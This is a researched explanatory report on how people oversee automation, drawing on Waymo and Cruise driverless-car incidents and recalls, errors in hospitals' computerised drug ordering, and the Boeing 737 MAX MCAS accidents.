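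Remote assistance has a larger gap as a safeguard, because assistants do not watch the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they respond to requests from the software. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. An assistant can help when the software registers uncertainty, but cannot object when it makes a wrong decision with high confidence. Making way for a school bus was a decision of the second kind, at least as the recall report describes it. Every company refused to tell the senator's office how often its cars request help, so the rate is unknown.

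### Closed freeways

The freeway failures began in Phoenix, where one Waymo on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. A company committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars were warned of closures. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall the software on 3,871 vehicles.

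In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that its software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, so the car used the closed lane to get around them. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, because the software put a reasonable aim ahead of a more important one. The remedy improved recognition, changed the software's priorities and made cars slow down whenever they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave remote assistants more scope to help cars that had entered one. It started updating the fleet on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June.

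On 5 November three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's description of the footage in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite the earlier corrections. Waymo noted that the Highway 101 incident caused no collision or injury. It then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but continued testing there with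 people behind the wheel.

In both cases, Waymo corrected one cause of a violation, and the same violation then happened for a different reason. After the incident with the ramp signs in Phoenix, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures, but a month later its cars entered a closure by driving between cones. After Waymo changed its cars' priorities at school buses, a car passed one because it relied on what an assistant told it. The public and the police see cars passing buses as a single problem, while the engineers see several, so an engineer can truthfully report having fixed the fault just before it seems to happen again.

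### One fault in many cars

Seven Waymo cars made the same wrong turn into the same roadworks on one day. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to do this, because when one misreads a sign, the next may still read it correctly. Waymo's cars run the same software and have much the same view of a sign, so their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to go wrong in the same situations.

Suppose, for illustration, that seven vehicles approach a closure and each has a 1% chance of misreading it. If their errors are independent, there is a 6.8% chance that at least one will drive in and almost no chance that all seven will. If all seven react identically, there is a 99% chance that none will drive in and a 1% chance that they all will. The average is 0.07 vehicles in both cases, so nobody could tell a fleet from separate drivers by the yearly total. But a road crew would face a very different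 event if seven cars drove in rather than one. Real fleets fall somewhere in between because each car arrives at a different moment and in different traffic.

A software release can also make every car in a fleet worse at handling school buses at once, which doesn't happen to human drivers as a group. Waymo's safety record covers many millions of miles driven by a long series of software versions, so a good record for earlier versions is only indirect evidence about the next. The school-bus recall covered 11 weeks of releases. The freeway recall covered software going back to March 2022, so that weakness was probably an old one that showed up only when the cars met certain roadworks.

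The same uniformity can help an overseer, because it makes a fleet's errors cluster a great deal. Schneier and Sanders argued that AI errors lack the clustering that makes human errors easier to find, but they were writing about chatbots. Waymo's engineers looked for the school-bus fault because the rate of such events had risen. In Phoenix, the committee started its review nine days after the first car went wrong alone and one day after five cars went wrong together.

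Tickets also affect driverless fleets differently from human drivers. Pickford told Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend once they have a ticket, whereas "The Waymos were not learning". Waymo paid each of its 25 tickets on time, which he took as proof that the company knew what its cars were doing. A ticket does not change how a fleet drives until an engineer changes the software, but that change can then reach thousands of cars within two weeks. The change may still not fix the problem, as the passings in December showed.

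### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected what might be deep water, slowed down, and kept going. The error was in the car's response, not its detection, as it was with the cars that stopped for a school bus and then left. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads where and when the flood risk was high. It decided on a recall four days later. When it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May, it was still developing the permanent remedy for the 3,791 recalled vehicles.

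| Fault | First event in the recall report | First limit or correction | Decision to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 22 September 2025 | Software from 5 November (44 days) | 2 December (71 days) |
| Entering freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | Driving limits on or after 20 April (at least 9 days); software from 16 June (66 days) | 8 June (58 days) |
| Driving on into floodwater | 20 April 2026 | Driving limits the same day | 24 April (4 days) |

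Limiting where the cars go was the fastest response because nobody had to understand the fault first. Waymo never did this for school buses. It would have lost some of the busiest hours of the day, and it thought the risk too small to justify that. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove nearly 13 million miles between the first known event and the first cars receiving the correction.

### The Cruise collision

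The most serious case of a routine applied in the wrong situation is the Cruise collision of October 2023 in San Francisco. The car hit a pedestrian, then dragged the person while pulling over. Pulling over is normally the right response to a collision, but here the safe course was to stay put because the pedestrian was under the car. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are designed to do something similar, typically moving to the side of the road, when they can't reach an assistant in time.

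A human driver might also fail to realise that a person was trapped, but most would have seen the impact and got out to look. The Cruise car had nobody in the driver's seat to do this. Removing the driver eliminates a source of errors, but also the person best placed to notice that something very strange has happened.

Cruise lost both its California permits, one for commercial service and one for testing without a driver. Waymo has committed many more violations but has lost only its access to freeways. Harm explains much of the difference, since nobody was injured when Waymo's cars passed school buses. Candour also explains much of it, since Waymo's recall reports give causes and dates in some detail, while Cruise did not report fully on its crash.

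### Where oversight came late

Federal crash reporting works quickly for the events it covers. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anybody triggers no such report, even though the violation is a warning that harm might follow. In its questions to Waymo, NHTSA treats such incidents as a separate category, outside the reporting order. The agency opened its school-bus investigation 25 days after the Atlanta passing, based on a video that a bystander happened to take.

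Recalls came later still. All the affected cars had the school-bus correction 15 days before Waymo decided to file a recall. In the meantime, an NHTSA official had written to ask whether the company planned to file one (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By then the recall could not repair anything, but it put the cause on the public record and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to test. NHTSA began that test on 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the software.

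Local authorities noticed more problems than federal ones did but had less power to act on them. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017, so Austin could only ticket the cars and ask the company for changes. The city has kept a list of problems since 2023. By March 2026 the list had 230 entries, including cars that blocked traffic or ignored police officers. During a mass shooting on 1 March, a Waymo blocked an ambulance until a police officer got in and drove it away, within about 90 seconds. Austin had trained its emergency crews for this, and the procedure for moving the car worked. Officials said the delay did not significantly affect the response.

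In the spring, Texas and California began treating traffic violations by driverless cars as grounds for action, even without a crash. From the end of May 2026, Texas has required companies to obtain authorisation and to certify in writing that their vehicles can obey traffic laws. California adopted new regulations on 28 April. They let officers cite a driverless car and let emergency officials order a company to clear its fleet from an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

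Under California's freeway ban, the DMV also decides when the cars may return. In April and again in May, Waymo imposed its own restrictions and lifted them once it was satisfied with its corrections. This time it has to show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has set no date for a decision.

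## Computerised prescribing in hospitals

Unlike a driverless car, which takes over the whole task of driving, prescribing software takes over only part of a doctor's task: writing the order, delivering it and doing some of the checking. Hospital doctors used to write drug orders by hand on a paper chart. With electronic ordering, often called computerised physician order entry, the doctor selects the patient, drug, dose and timing on a screen, and the order goes straight to the pharmacy. A pharmacist still reviews it and a nurse still gives the drug. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2009 law paid American hospitals and clinics more than $30 billion to adopt electronic records, and that over 95% of hospitals did so.

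### Which errors disappeared

Typed orders are legible, and a form that rejects blank fields stops prescribers from leaving out the dose. The form can also prevent the trailing zero that makes "1.0 mg" look like 10 mg. The software can compare each new order with the patient's allergies and other drugs, so fewer dangerous interactions go unchecked.

Electronic prescribing reduces some kinds of error more than others. *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* (2012) compared Australian hospital wards before and after they adopted these systems. Serious procedural errors, such as incomplete or unclear orders, fell from 81 in 1,053 admissions to 3 in 629. Serious clinical errors, such as a wrong dose, fell only from 0.17 to 0.13 per admission, a drop that could be due to chance. As a result, clinical errors made up 97% of serious errors afterwards,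 up from 69%.

The best-known early evidence comes from *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (Bates, Leape and colleagues, 1998), which counted serious medication errors that nobody intercepted before they reached the patient. These are undetected errors in the sense used here. On six units of a large hospital, the rate fell by 55%, from 10.7 per 1,000 patient-days in the six months before electronic ordering to 4.86 in a nine-month period after it. Half the units also changed how their pharmacists and other staff worked together, which brought no further benefit.

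Most of the improvement was in errors that could have injured someone but didn't, which fell by 84%. Preventable injuries fell by only 17%, from 4.69 to 3.88 per 1,000 patient-days, and this too could be chance. Injuries made up 44% of the undetected errors before the change and 80% after it. But Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues (2014) later pooled the available studies in *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* and found about half as many preventable injuries and half as many errors with electronic ordering.

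### Errors that the screen made easier

In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) identified 22 ways in which a teaching hospital's computerised ordering system made errors more likely. Between 2002 and 2004 they interviewed and shadowed staff at the 750-bed hospital and surveyed 261 junior doctors.

The screen listed the dose sizes that the pharmacy stocked, and some doctors mistook them for dosing advice. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy stocked 10 mg units, a doctor might order 10 mg. Over a three-month period, 73% of the doctors had used the display to find a low dose of a drug they rarely prescribed. Doctors also had to enter a new dose and cancel the old one in separate steps, so a patient could receive both. If a doctor entered an order for "tomorrow" just after midnight, it was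 carried out a day late.

An existing check also stopped working. Antibiotic approvals usually lapsed after three days, and the hospital put reminder stickers on the paper charts. Doctors who ordered on screen no longer saw the stickers, and 83% of them had noticed unintended gaps in treatment.

Critics replied that the system dated from the late 1960s and that the one hospital in the study no longer used it (American Medical News, 2005). Koppel and colleagues also didn't compare the system with paper orders, and they surveyed doctors about risks instead of counting injuries. Their study therefore can't show that electronic ordering did more harm than good, and they didn't claim that it did.

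Newer software has not removed the problem. In *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* (2024), Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied an Australian children's hospital that adopted electronic ordering in 2016. Pharmacists reviewed 35,322 orders for errors with at least moderate potential for harm, and judged whether the system's design or functions had probably contributed to each error. The rates below are calculated from the study's counts.

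| Time since introduction | All errors per 100 orders | Technology-related | Other | Technology-related share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 70 days | 4.7 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 31% |
| One year | 3.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Four years | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 43% |

Errors unrelated to the technology fell by more than half over four years. Technology-related errors fell at first but then rose again, and their rate at four years was not reliably different from the starting rate. At four years, they made up 22 of the 28 errors with major or serious potential for harm. Duplicated treatment was the most common technology-related error, much as Koppel and colleagues would have predicted. When the pharmacists re-entered the technology-related errors in a test copy of the software, it had a safeguard against only a third of them.

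### An order for the wrong patient

At Koppel's hospital the system listed patients alphabetically in small type, and some screens did not show the patient's name. Because of these displays, 55% of the doctors had difficulty telling which patient they were ordering for, and 23% had this difficulty at least a few times a week.

Suppose a doctor wants to prescribe a blood thinner for Mr Johnson but clicks on Mr Johnston, one line below, and enters the usual dose. The software compares the drug with Johnston's allergies and finds no conflict. The pharmacist receives a legible, complete order for a common drug at a normal dose. A bar-code scan at the bedside confirms that Johnston's wristband matches the order. Johnston gets a drug he doesn't need, and Johnson doesn't get the drug the doctor meant to prescribe for him.

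The pharmacist could still catch the error by asking why Johnston needs a blood thinner, but nothing in the order prompts the question. A scrawled order would have made some pharmacists phone the doctor, who might then have noticed the wrong name. *Indication based prescribing prevents wrong patient medication errors* lists several cues that doctors lost with the paper chart, including its thickness, the handwriting and the patient's list of medical problems. In eye-tracking simulations summarised by AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, doctors checked the patient's identity only 62% of the time.

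Prescribing for the wrong patient is not a wholly new error, since doctors also wrote in the wrong paper chart. But an electronic order for the wrong patient looks the same as a correct one.

### Searching for cancelled orders

Reports from staff had suggested about nine wrong-patient orders a year at an average hospital, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) instead searched computer records for orders that a clinician cancelled within ten minutes and then, within another ten, entered for a different patient. To test the method, they telephoned clinicians soon afterwards and found that 170 of 223 such events (76%) were wrong-patient orders. They estimated that four hospitals had 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009, or 58 per 100,000 orders, and that one inpatient in 37 had an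 order placed for them that was meant for somebody else.

According to Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, the telephone calls also showed that interruptions explained 80.6% of the errors, while clicks on a neighbouring name, as in the Johnston example, explained only 10.6%. Researchers had commonly blamed such clicks, relying on surveys and focus groups. A doctor who turns away to answer a question may come back to the wrong record, and the resulting order looks just as normal to the pharmacist.

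Adelman and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians. One group worked as before. Another saw an alert with the patient's name, sex and age and had to click to confirm it. A third had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before ordering. The odds that an order was cancelled and re-entered fell by 16% with the click and by 40% with the typing. Typing took 6.6 seconds each time, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, so a doctor who started 100 ordering sessions in a shift would lose 11 minutes.

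This method counts only errors that clinicians notice themselves within minutes. If nobody notices and cancels a wrong-patient order, the search misses it. The trial therefore shows a drop in unnoticed errors only if clinicians in all three groups noticed about the same share of their mistakes. That seems likely, but a doctor who has just typed a patient's initials might feel surer and check less carefully afterwards, which would also lower the count. Spector and colleagues defend the method by arguing that noticed and unnoticed errors have the same causes, and that noticed errors are common enough for trials to give clear answers.

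National guidance recommended letting doctors open only one patient's record at a time, but a trial covering 12.1 million orders found no fewer wrong-patient orders than with a limit of four. In newborn intensive care, many babies had names such as "Babygirl Jackson". Using the mother's first name instead, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson", reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 36%, and American hospitals have had to use distinct names for newborns since 2019. Spector and colleagues are now extending the search to orders that doctors re-enter for the same patient with a different dose, route or frequency. In early tests on changes in frequency, 130 of 151 events were real errors.

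### Why one system had different results at two hospitals

Fewer prescribing errors do not guarantee that more patients survive. Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced a commercial ordering system over six days in October 2002. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) examined 1,942 children transferred there from other hospitals. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 died (2.8%), compared with 36 of 548 (6.6%) in the five months after it. After adjustment for other risks, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the change (95% interval 1.94 to 5.55). However, a separate study at the same hospital had found fewer injuries from drugs after the change, according to The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006).

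Delay could explain both findings. Staff could no longer enter orders before a child arrived, a nurse had to activate each order, and the screens sometimes froze. Carcillo said in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that an order that had taken seconds by hand could now take 10 to 20 clicks. Doctors couldn't add orders while a pharmacist was using the record, and nurses now had to wait for an order to go through the system before getting urgent drugs from a dispensing machine. A pharmacist who checks the drug and dose will approve an order that comes too late if it is otherwise correct.

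A children's hospital in Seattle later introduced the same system. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, found that mortality in its intensive care unit fell from 4.22% in the 13 months before to 3.46% in the 13 months after, a difference that could be due to chance. Among children transferred from elsewhere, mortality fell from 9.6% to 6.3%. If their odds of death had risen as much as in Pittsburgh, about a quarter of them would have died.

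Leaders from the two hospitals had met beforehand to discuss what went wrong. Del Beccaro and colleagues' hospital therefore had standard sets of orders that took less time to enter, a way to get drugs outside the system in emergencies, and a general rule that doctors and nurses should still talk face to face. These changes address most of the delays in Pittsburgh, so how each hospital introduced the software probably mattered more than the software itself.

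The comparison is still loose. Seven specialists who reviewed the two studies in Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, called them "almost non-comparable" because their designs and the hospitals' methods differed so much. Neither study had a control group, so something other than the ordering system may have contributed to the deaths in Pittsburgh, though the season is an unlikely explanation because the same five months were compared in both years. The same caution applies to reported benefits. Friedman (2010) describes a 20% fall in mortality at a Stanford children's hospital after it adopted electronic ordering, but the hospital was also improving its emergency response and staffing at the time.

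### Testing the software with dangerous orders

The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that rates American hospitals, tests their ordering software with planted errors. A hospital enters 10 to 14 invented patients into its working system, with ages, weights, allergies and laboratory results. A prescriber then enters a set of orders for them, many of them dangerous, and records any warnings. Leapfrog Group (2010) reported that in the first round, from 2008 to 2010, the software at 214 hospitals missed half of the routine errors and a third of the potentially fatal ones.

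Almost 3,000 hospitals used the test in 2024. Co and colleagues put recent scores at about 75%. Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) requires alerts on at least 60% of the test errors, so a hospital can meet the standard with software that misses 40% of them.

Hospitals' own settings explain many of the misses. Co and colleagues tested a commercial drug database with every alert switched on, and it scored 94%. Hospitals using the same database averaged 65.7% in 2018, with scores from 24% to 100%. For drugs that were unsafe given the patient's diagnosis, the database caught every test error, while the hospitals caught 36%. The brand of record system made almost no difference. Two of the researchers work for the database's vendor, which has an interest in blaming the settings, but some hospitals scored 100%, which supports their explanation.

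Even a perfect score on the test would not help Mr Johnston, because the test covers orders that are dangerous for the patient named on them, and a blood thinner at a normal dose may not break any rule in his record.

### Ignored alerts

Hospitals have a good reason to switch some alerts off, because doctors who see too many start to dismiss important ones along with trivial ones. This problem is known as alert fatigue. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022), a study of two Saudi hospitals, warns that too many alerts can also create a false sense of security. At Koppel's hospital, some doctors ignored allergy notices, partly because the notices were sometimes false and appeared only after the doctors had placed the order. The doctors said the late notices encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacists.

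Leapfrog's test measures whether a warning appears, but a patient's safety also depends on whether the doctor acts on it. According to Co and colleagues' figures, a typical hospital that switched on every alert would raise the share of dangerous orders that trigger a warning from 66% to 94%. If doctors then became 30% less likely to act on each warning, the hospital would catch no more errors than before but would interrupt its doctors much more often.

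New alerts can also be hard to evaluate. AHRQ (2022), the US agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a project in Chicago and New York that tested alerts about the medical reason for a drug. The rate at which doctors abandoned an order before signing it and then placed it for another patient rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders. This suggests the alerts made some doctors notice they had the wrong record open. But cancellations after signing changed only slightly, so it is unclear how many of these errors would have got through without the alerts.

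A photograph of the patient on the ordering screen can restore a cue that helps staff notice errors, without adding another alert. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that the odds of an order being cancelled and re-entered at a children's hospital system were 40% lower when the patient's record included a photograph. They adjusted for differences between patients, staff and types of order, but did not assign the photographs at random.

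## The Boeing 737 MAX and what pilots were expected to recognise

Airline pilots have overseen automation for decades, and flying has become far safer in that time. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations by their technology and gives a ten-year average accident rate for each. The figures for the third and fourth generations are for 2025. Those for the first two, which now fly very little, are the last ones Airbus plotted.

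| Generation | Typical technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| First (from 1952) | Dials, gauges and early autopilots | 2.45 |
| Second (from 1964) | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| Third (from 1980) | Electronic displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| Fourth (from 1988) | Computerised controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

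The mix of accidents also changed. Crews flew working aircraft into the ground 87% less often in the third generation of aircraft than in the second. Fatal losses of control were 91% rarer in the fourth generation than in the third, and Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports none in the fourth generation in the past decade.

Automation doesn't account for all of the improvement, since training, regulation and airlines' safety practices also improved over the same period. Airbus also has an interest in grouping aircraft by generation, because its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. But Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) shows the same trend, with a fatal accident rate 60% lower in the latest decade than in the one before. Both manufacturers leave out the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators have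 not yet classified its cause.

US regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. It belongs to the third of the generations into which Airbus classifies airliners. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading.

### Mode errors and automation surprises

In the 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods used surveys and flight simulators to study how airline pilots work with cockpit automation. One problem they described is mode error, in which a pilot acts as if the automation were in a different mode. On some airliners, for example, one dial sets either the angle or the speed of a descent, depending on the mode. A pilot who enters 3.3 to descend at 3.3 degrees while the autopilot is in the other mode gets a much steeper descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

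An automation surprise is a broader event, in which the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected. Surprises are most likely when the automation acts without a recent instruction, gives few signs of what it is doing, and works in ways the crew don't fully understand. All three conditions applied to the new software on the 737 MAX. Most of the plane's pilots had never heard of the software, so they could hardly have mistaken which mode it was in.

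### One faulty sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions these tend to push its nose up when the angle of attack is already high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, and if it gets too large, the wings lose much of their lift, which is called a stall. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash, explains that MCAS also made the aircraft handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

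The original version worked as follows:

1. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.
2. If that sensor's reading was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed.
3. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. This is called trimming, and it relieves the pilot of having to keep pulling on the control column.
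4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

A pilot who reversed only part of each MCAS movement of the stabiliser would face a stronger nose-down push each time. Without any correction, two full movements would take the stabiliser to its limit. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser on a 737, but Boeing had to disable this safeguard while MCAS was operating.

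The faulty reading also set off other warnings. The captain's control column shook noisily to warn of a stall, and messages indicated that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. These warnings began before MCAS activated, and they suggested a stall or an instrument problem. Pilots can usually tell that the stabiliser is moving because a wheel beside them spins, but the noise of the shaking column may have drowned out the wheel's sound.

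The approved design included an alert that would have pointed pilots to the sensor itself by warning them that the two angle-of-attack readings disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing had found the error after the aircraft entered service, judged that it was not a safety problem, and scheduled the correction for the next update of the display software.

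### The two accidents

Lion Air flight 610 crashed after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its left sensor, which engineers had fitted the day before, read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. The stall warning began as the aircraft lifted off, and MCAS activated once the flaps were up. Over about six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain kept trimming it back up. Meanwhile, the first officer searched for the unreliable-airspeed checklist and then read it out. The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and within a minute the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

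Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Shortly after take-off, its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what followed, based on the preliminary Ethiopian report. The captain reversed only part of the first MCAS movement. After the second, the crew discussed and then used the cut-out switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. This was the correct procedure, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column and found they couldn't trim the aircraft by hand. About half a minute before the crash, they seem to have switched the motor back on. They trimmed only briefly, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

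The crews in both accidents noticed within seconds that something was wrong. The Lion Air crew never identified the cause. The Ethiopian crew understood enough of it to choose the right switches, but by then the aircraft was already hard to control.

### The response Boeing assumed

Before regulators approve an aircraft, its manufacturer must rate how serious each possible failure would be. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement as "major", the second-lowest of four grades, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating relied on assumptions about pilots that Boeing used for all its models. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

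| Assumption about pilots | What happened |
|---|---|
| They readily recognise an unwanted movement and can override it with the normal controls | They pulled back on the column within seconds, but only some of them identified the stabiliser as the cause |
| They need no exceptional skill or strength | The Lion Air first officer pulled with a force of 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75 |
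| They trim away extra force immediately | The Lion Air captain usually did, but his first officer and the Ethiopian captain did so only in part |
| They follow the procedure they have memorised | The Lion Air crew never began it, and the Ethiopian crew began it with the aircraft badly out of trim |

The guidance also allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond within three seconds. On both Lion Air flights with the fault, the pilots pulled on the column about that quickly, but they were reacting to how heavy it felt. It took much longer to work out why it was heavy.

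The rating determined how reliable the sensors had to be. According to KNKT, a major failure is allowed once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion. KNKT estimated that a sensor on the 737 MAX failed about once in a million hours, though it based this on a single failure. Boeing's records for all 737s are better evidence. They show 25 false stall warnings, mostly from faulty sensors, in 240 million flight hours, or about one in 10 million. By either estimate, a single sensor was reliable enough to meet the requirement for a major failure.

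The calculation looks very different if pilots sometimes fail to recover. Let f be the rate of sensor failures per flight hour and m the chance that the crew then loses the aircraft. The rate of crashes is fm, which has to stay below one in a billion:

fm ≤ 10⁻⁹

If a sensor fails once in 10 million hours, crews must lose the aircraft in no more than 1 in 100 of those failures. If it fails once in a million hours, the limit is 1 in 1,000. The standard method leaves human error out of the probabilities, which amounts to assuming that crews never lose the aircraft after such a failure (m = 0). Crews lost two of the three flights on which MCAS is known to have acted on a false reading. Three flights are too few to estimate m, but if m were 1 in 100, the chance of losing two or more of them would be about 0.03%.

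### What the simulator left out

Boeing used a flight simulator to test how pilots reacted to an unwanted movement of the stabiliser. The NTSB found that Boeing had programmed only the movement and not the sensor fault that might cause it, so the control column did not shake and no messages about airspeed or altitude appeared. The pilots in the air had to explain these warnings as well as the movement, and most of the symptoms suggested a different problem.

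The tests were also milder than the fault. MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, and Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees in 2016, after the first assessment. KNKT found that no simulator test had allowed the full 2.5 degrees, although according to the NTSB, pilots reassessed the change in the simulator. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated movements but decided that these would be no worse than a single one, because pilots would correct each one with trim.

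The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. In seven recommendations to the FAA, it said that manufacturers should check their assumptions about pilots' responses against every alert that a failure could produce, on the 737 MAX and on other airliners, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might respond differently than assumed. It also said that the FAA should develop proper methods for testing such assumptions and require cockpit systems that help pilots see which action to take first.

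These problems were already known. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry warned that methods of assessing human error in aircraft design were unsatisfactory. In 2009, the crew of Air France flight 447, an Airbus, could not tell that blocked airspeed sensors had caused a series of failure messages. An NTSB official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) said that alarms had also overwhelmed crews in "very simple airplanes". More automation makes the problem worse, though, because one failed part can trigger alerts from every system that uses its data.

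### The flight of the day before

On 28 October 2018 a different Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor, and landed safely without knowing about MCAS. Pilots could therefore deal with the fault under the right conditions.

The captain had an important advantage because an engineer had told him before take-off about the earlier instrument trouble and the new angle-of-attack sensor. He mentioned the sensor in his briefing to the crew. When the warnings began, he compared the displays, decided that his own was wrong, and gave control to the first officer, whose instruments were working, which left him free to watch. The cockpit voice recorder on the next day's flight captured no discussion of the earlier problems, although they were in the aircraft's log.

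A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, warned that the aircraft was diving. The first officer then said that the column was too heavy to hold. The captain noticed that the stabiliser kept moving after the first officer stopped trimming, and he used the cut-out switches to turn off its motor. A few minutes later he turned the motor back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and switched the motor off for good. This confirmed that the motor was moving the stabiliser, but not why.

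The crew reached the switches after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 MCAS movements. Recognition took about 70 times as long as the three seconds assumed for a response, even with a useful briefing and an extra person watching. KNKT points out that the fault did not look like the one in the pilots' training. A runaway stabiliser normally keeps moving, but this one stopped whenever a pilot trimmed and started again five seconds later. The captain suspected an older system that also trims automatically, and reported that it was "running to the wrong direction".

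The captain flew on to Jakarta with the column shaking for the whole 96 minutes. In the log he recorded the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a warning light, but not the shaking, the moving stabiliser or the cut-out switches, which he had returned to normal. The engineer followed the procedure for an altitude disagreement, which could not have found a misaligned sensor, and released the aircraft. The captain also sent the airline a safety report overnight. Its safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after flight 610 crashed.

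### Design, maintenance, training and crew

Boeing initially placed much of the responsibility on the pilots. Koenig and Krisher reported in *Safety board* that Boeing believed crews should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. After the preliminary Indonesian report, Boeing pointed out that the earlier crew had used the cut-out switches, but that the report did not say whether the crew of flight 610 had.

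KNKT's findings partly support this argument. The first officer did not carry out the steps he should have known by heart, and he took nearly four minutes to find and begin the checklist. His training records mentioned difficulty with such procedures and with handling the aircraft. The two pilots communicated poorly, and neither declared an emergency, so air traffic control kept giving them new headings. But the checklist they were trying to follow dealt with airspeed rather than the stabiliser, and it required stable flight, which MCAS made impossible.

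KNKT also criticised the maintenance. The engineer who fitted the sensor said it had passed its installation test, but he did not record the readings, and the photographs he offered as evidence came from a different aircraft. When Boeing and the NTSB repeated the test with a sensor they had misaligned by 33 degrees, the test detected the fault. Performing the test properly would therefore probably have prevented the Lion Air accident.

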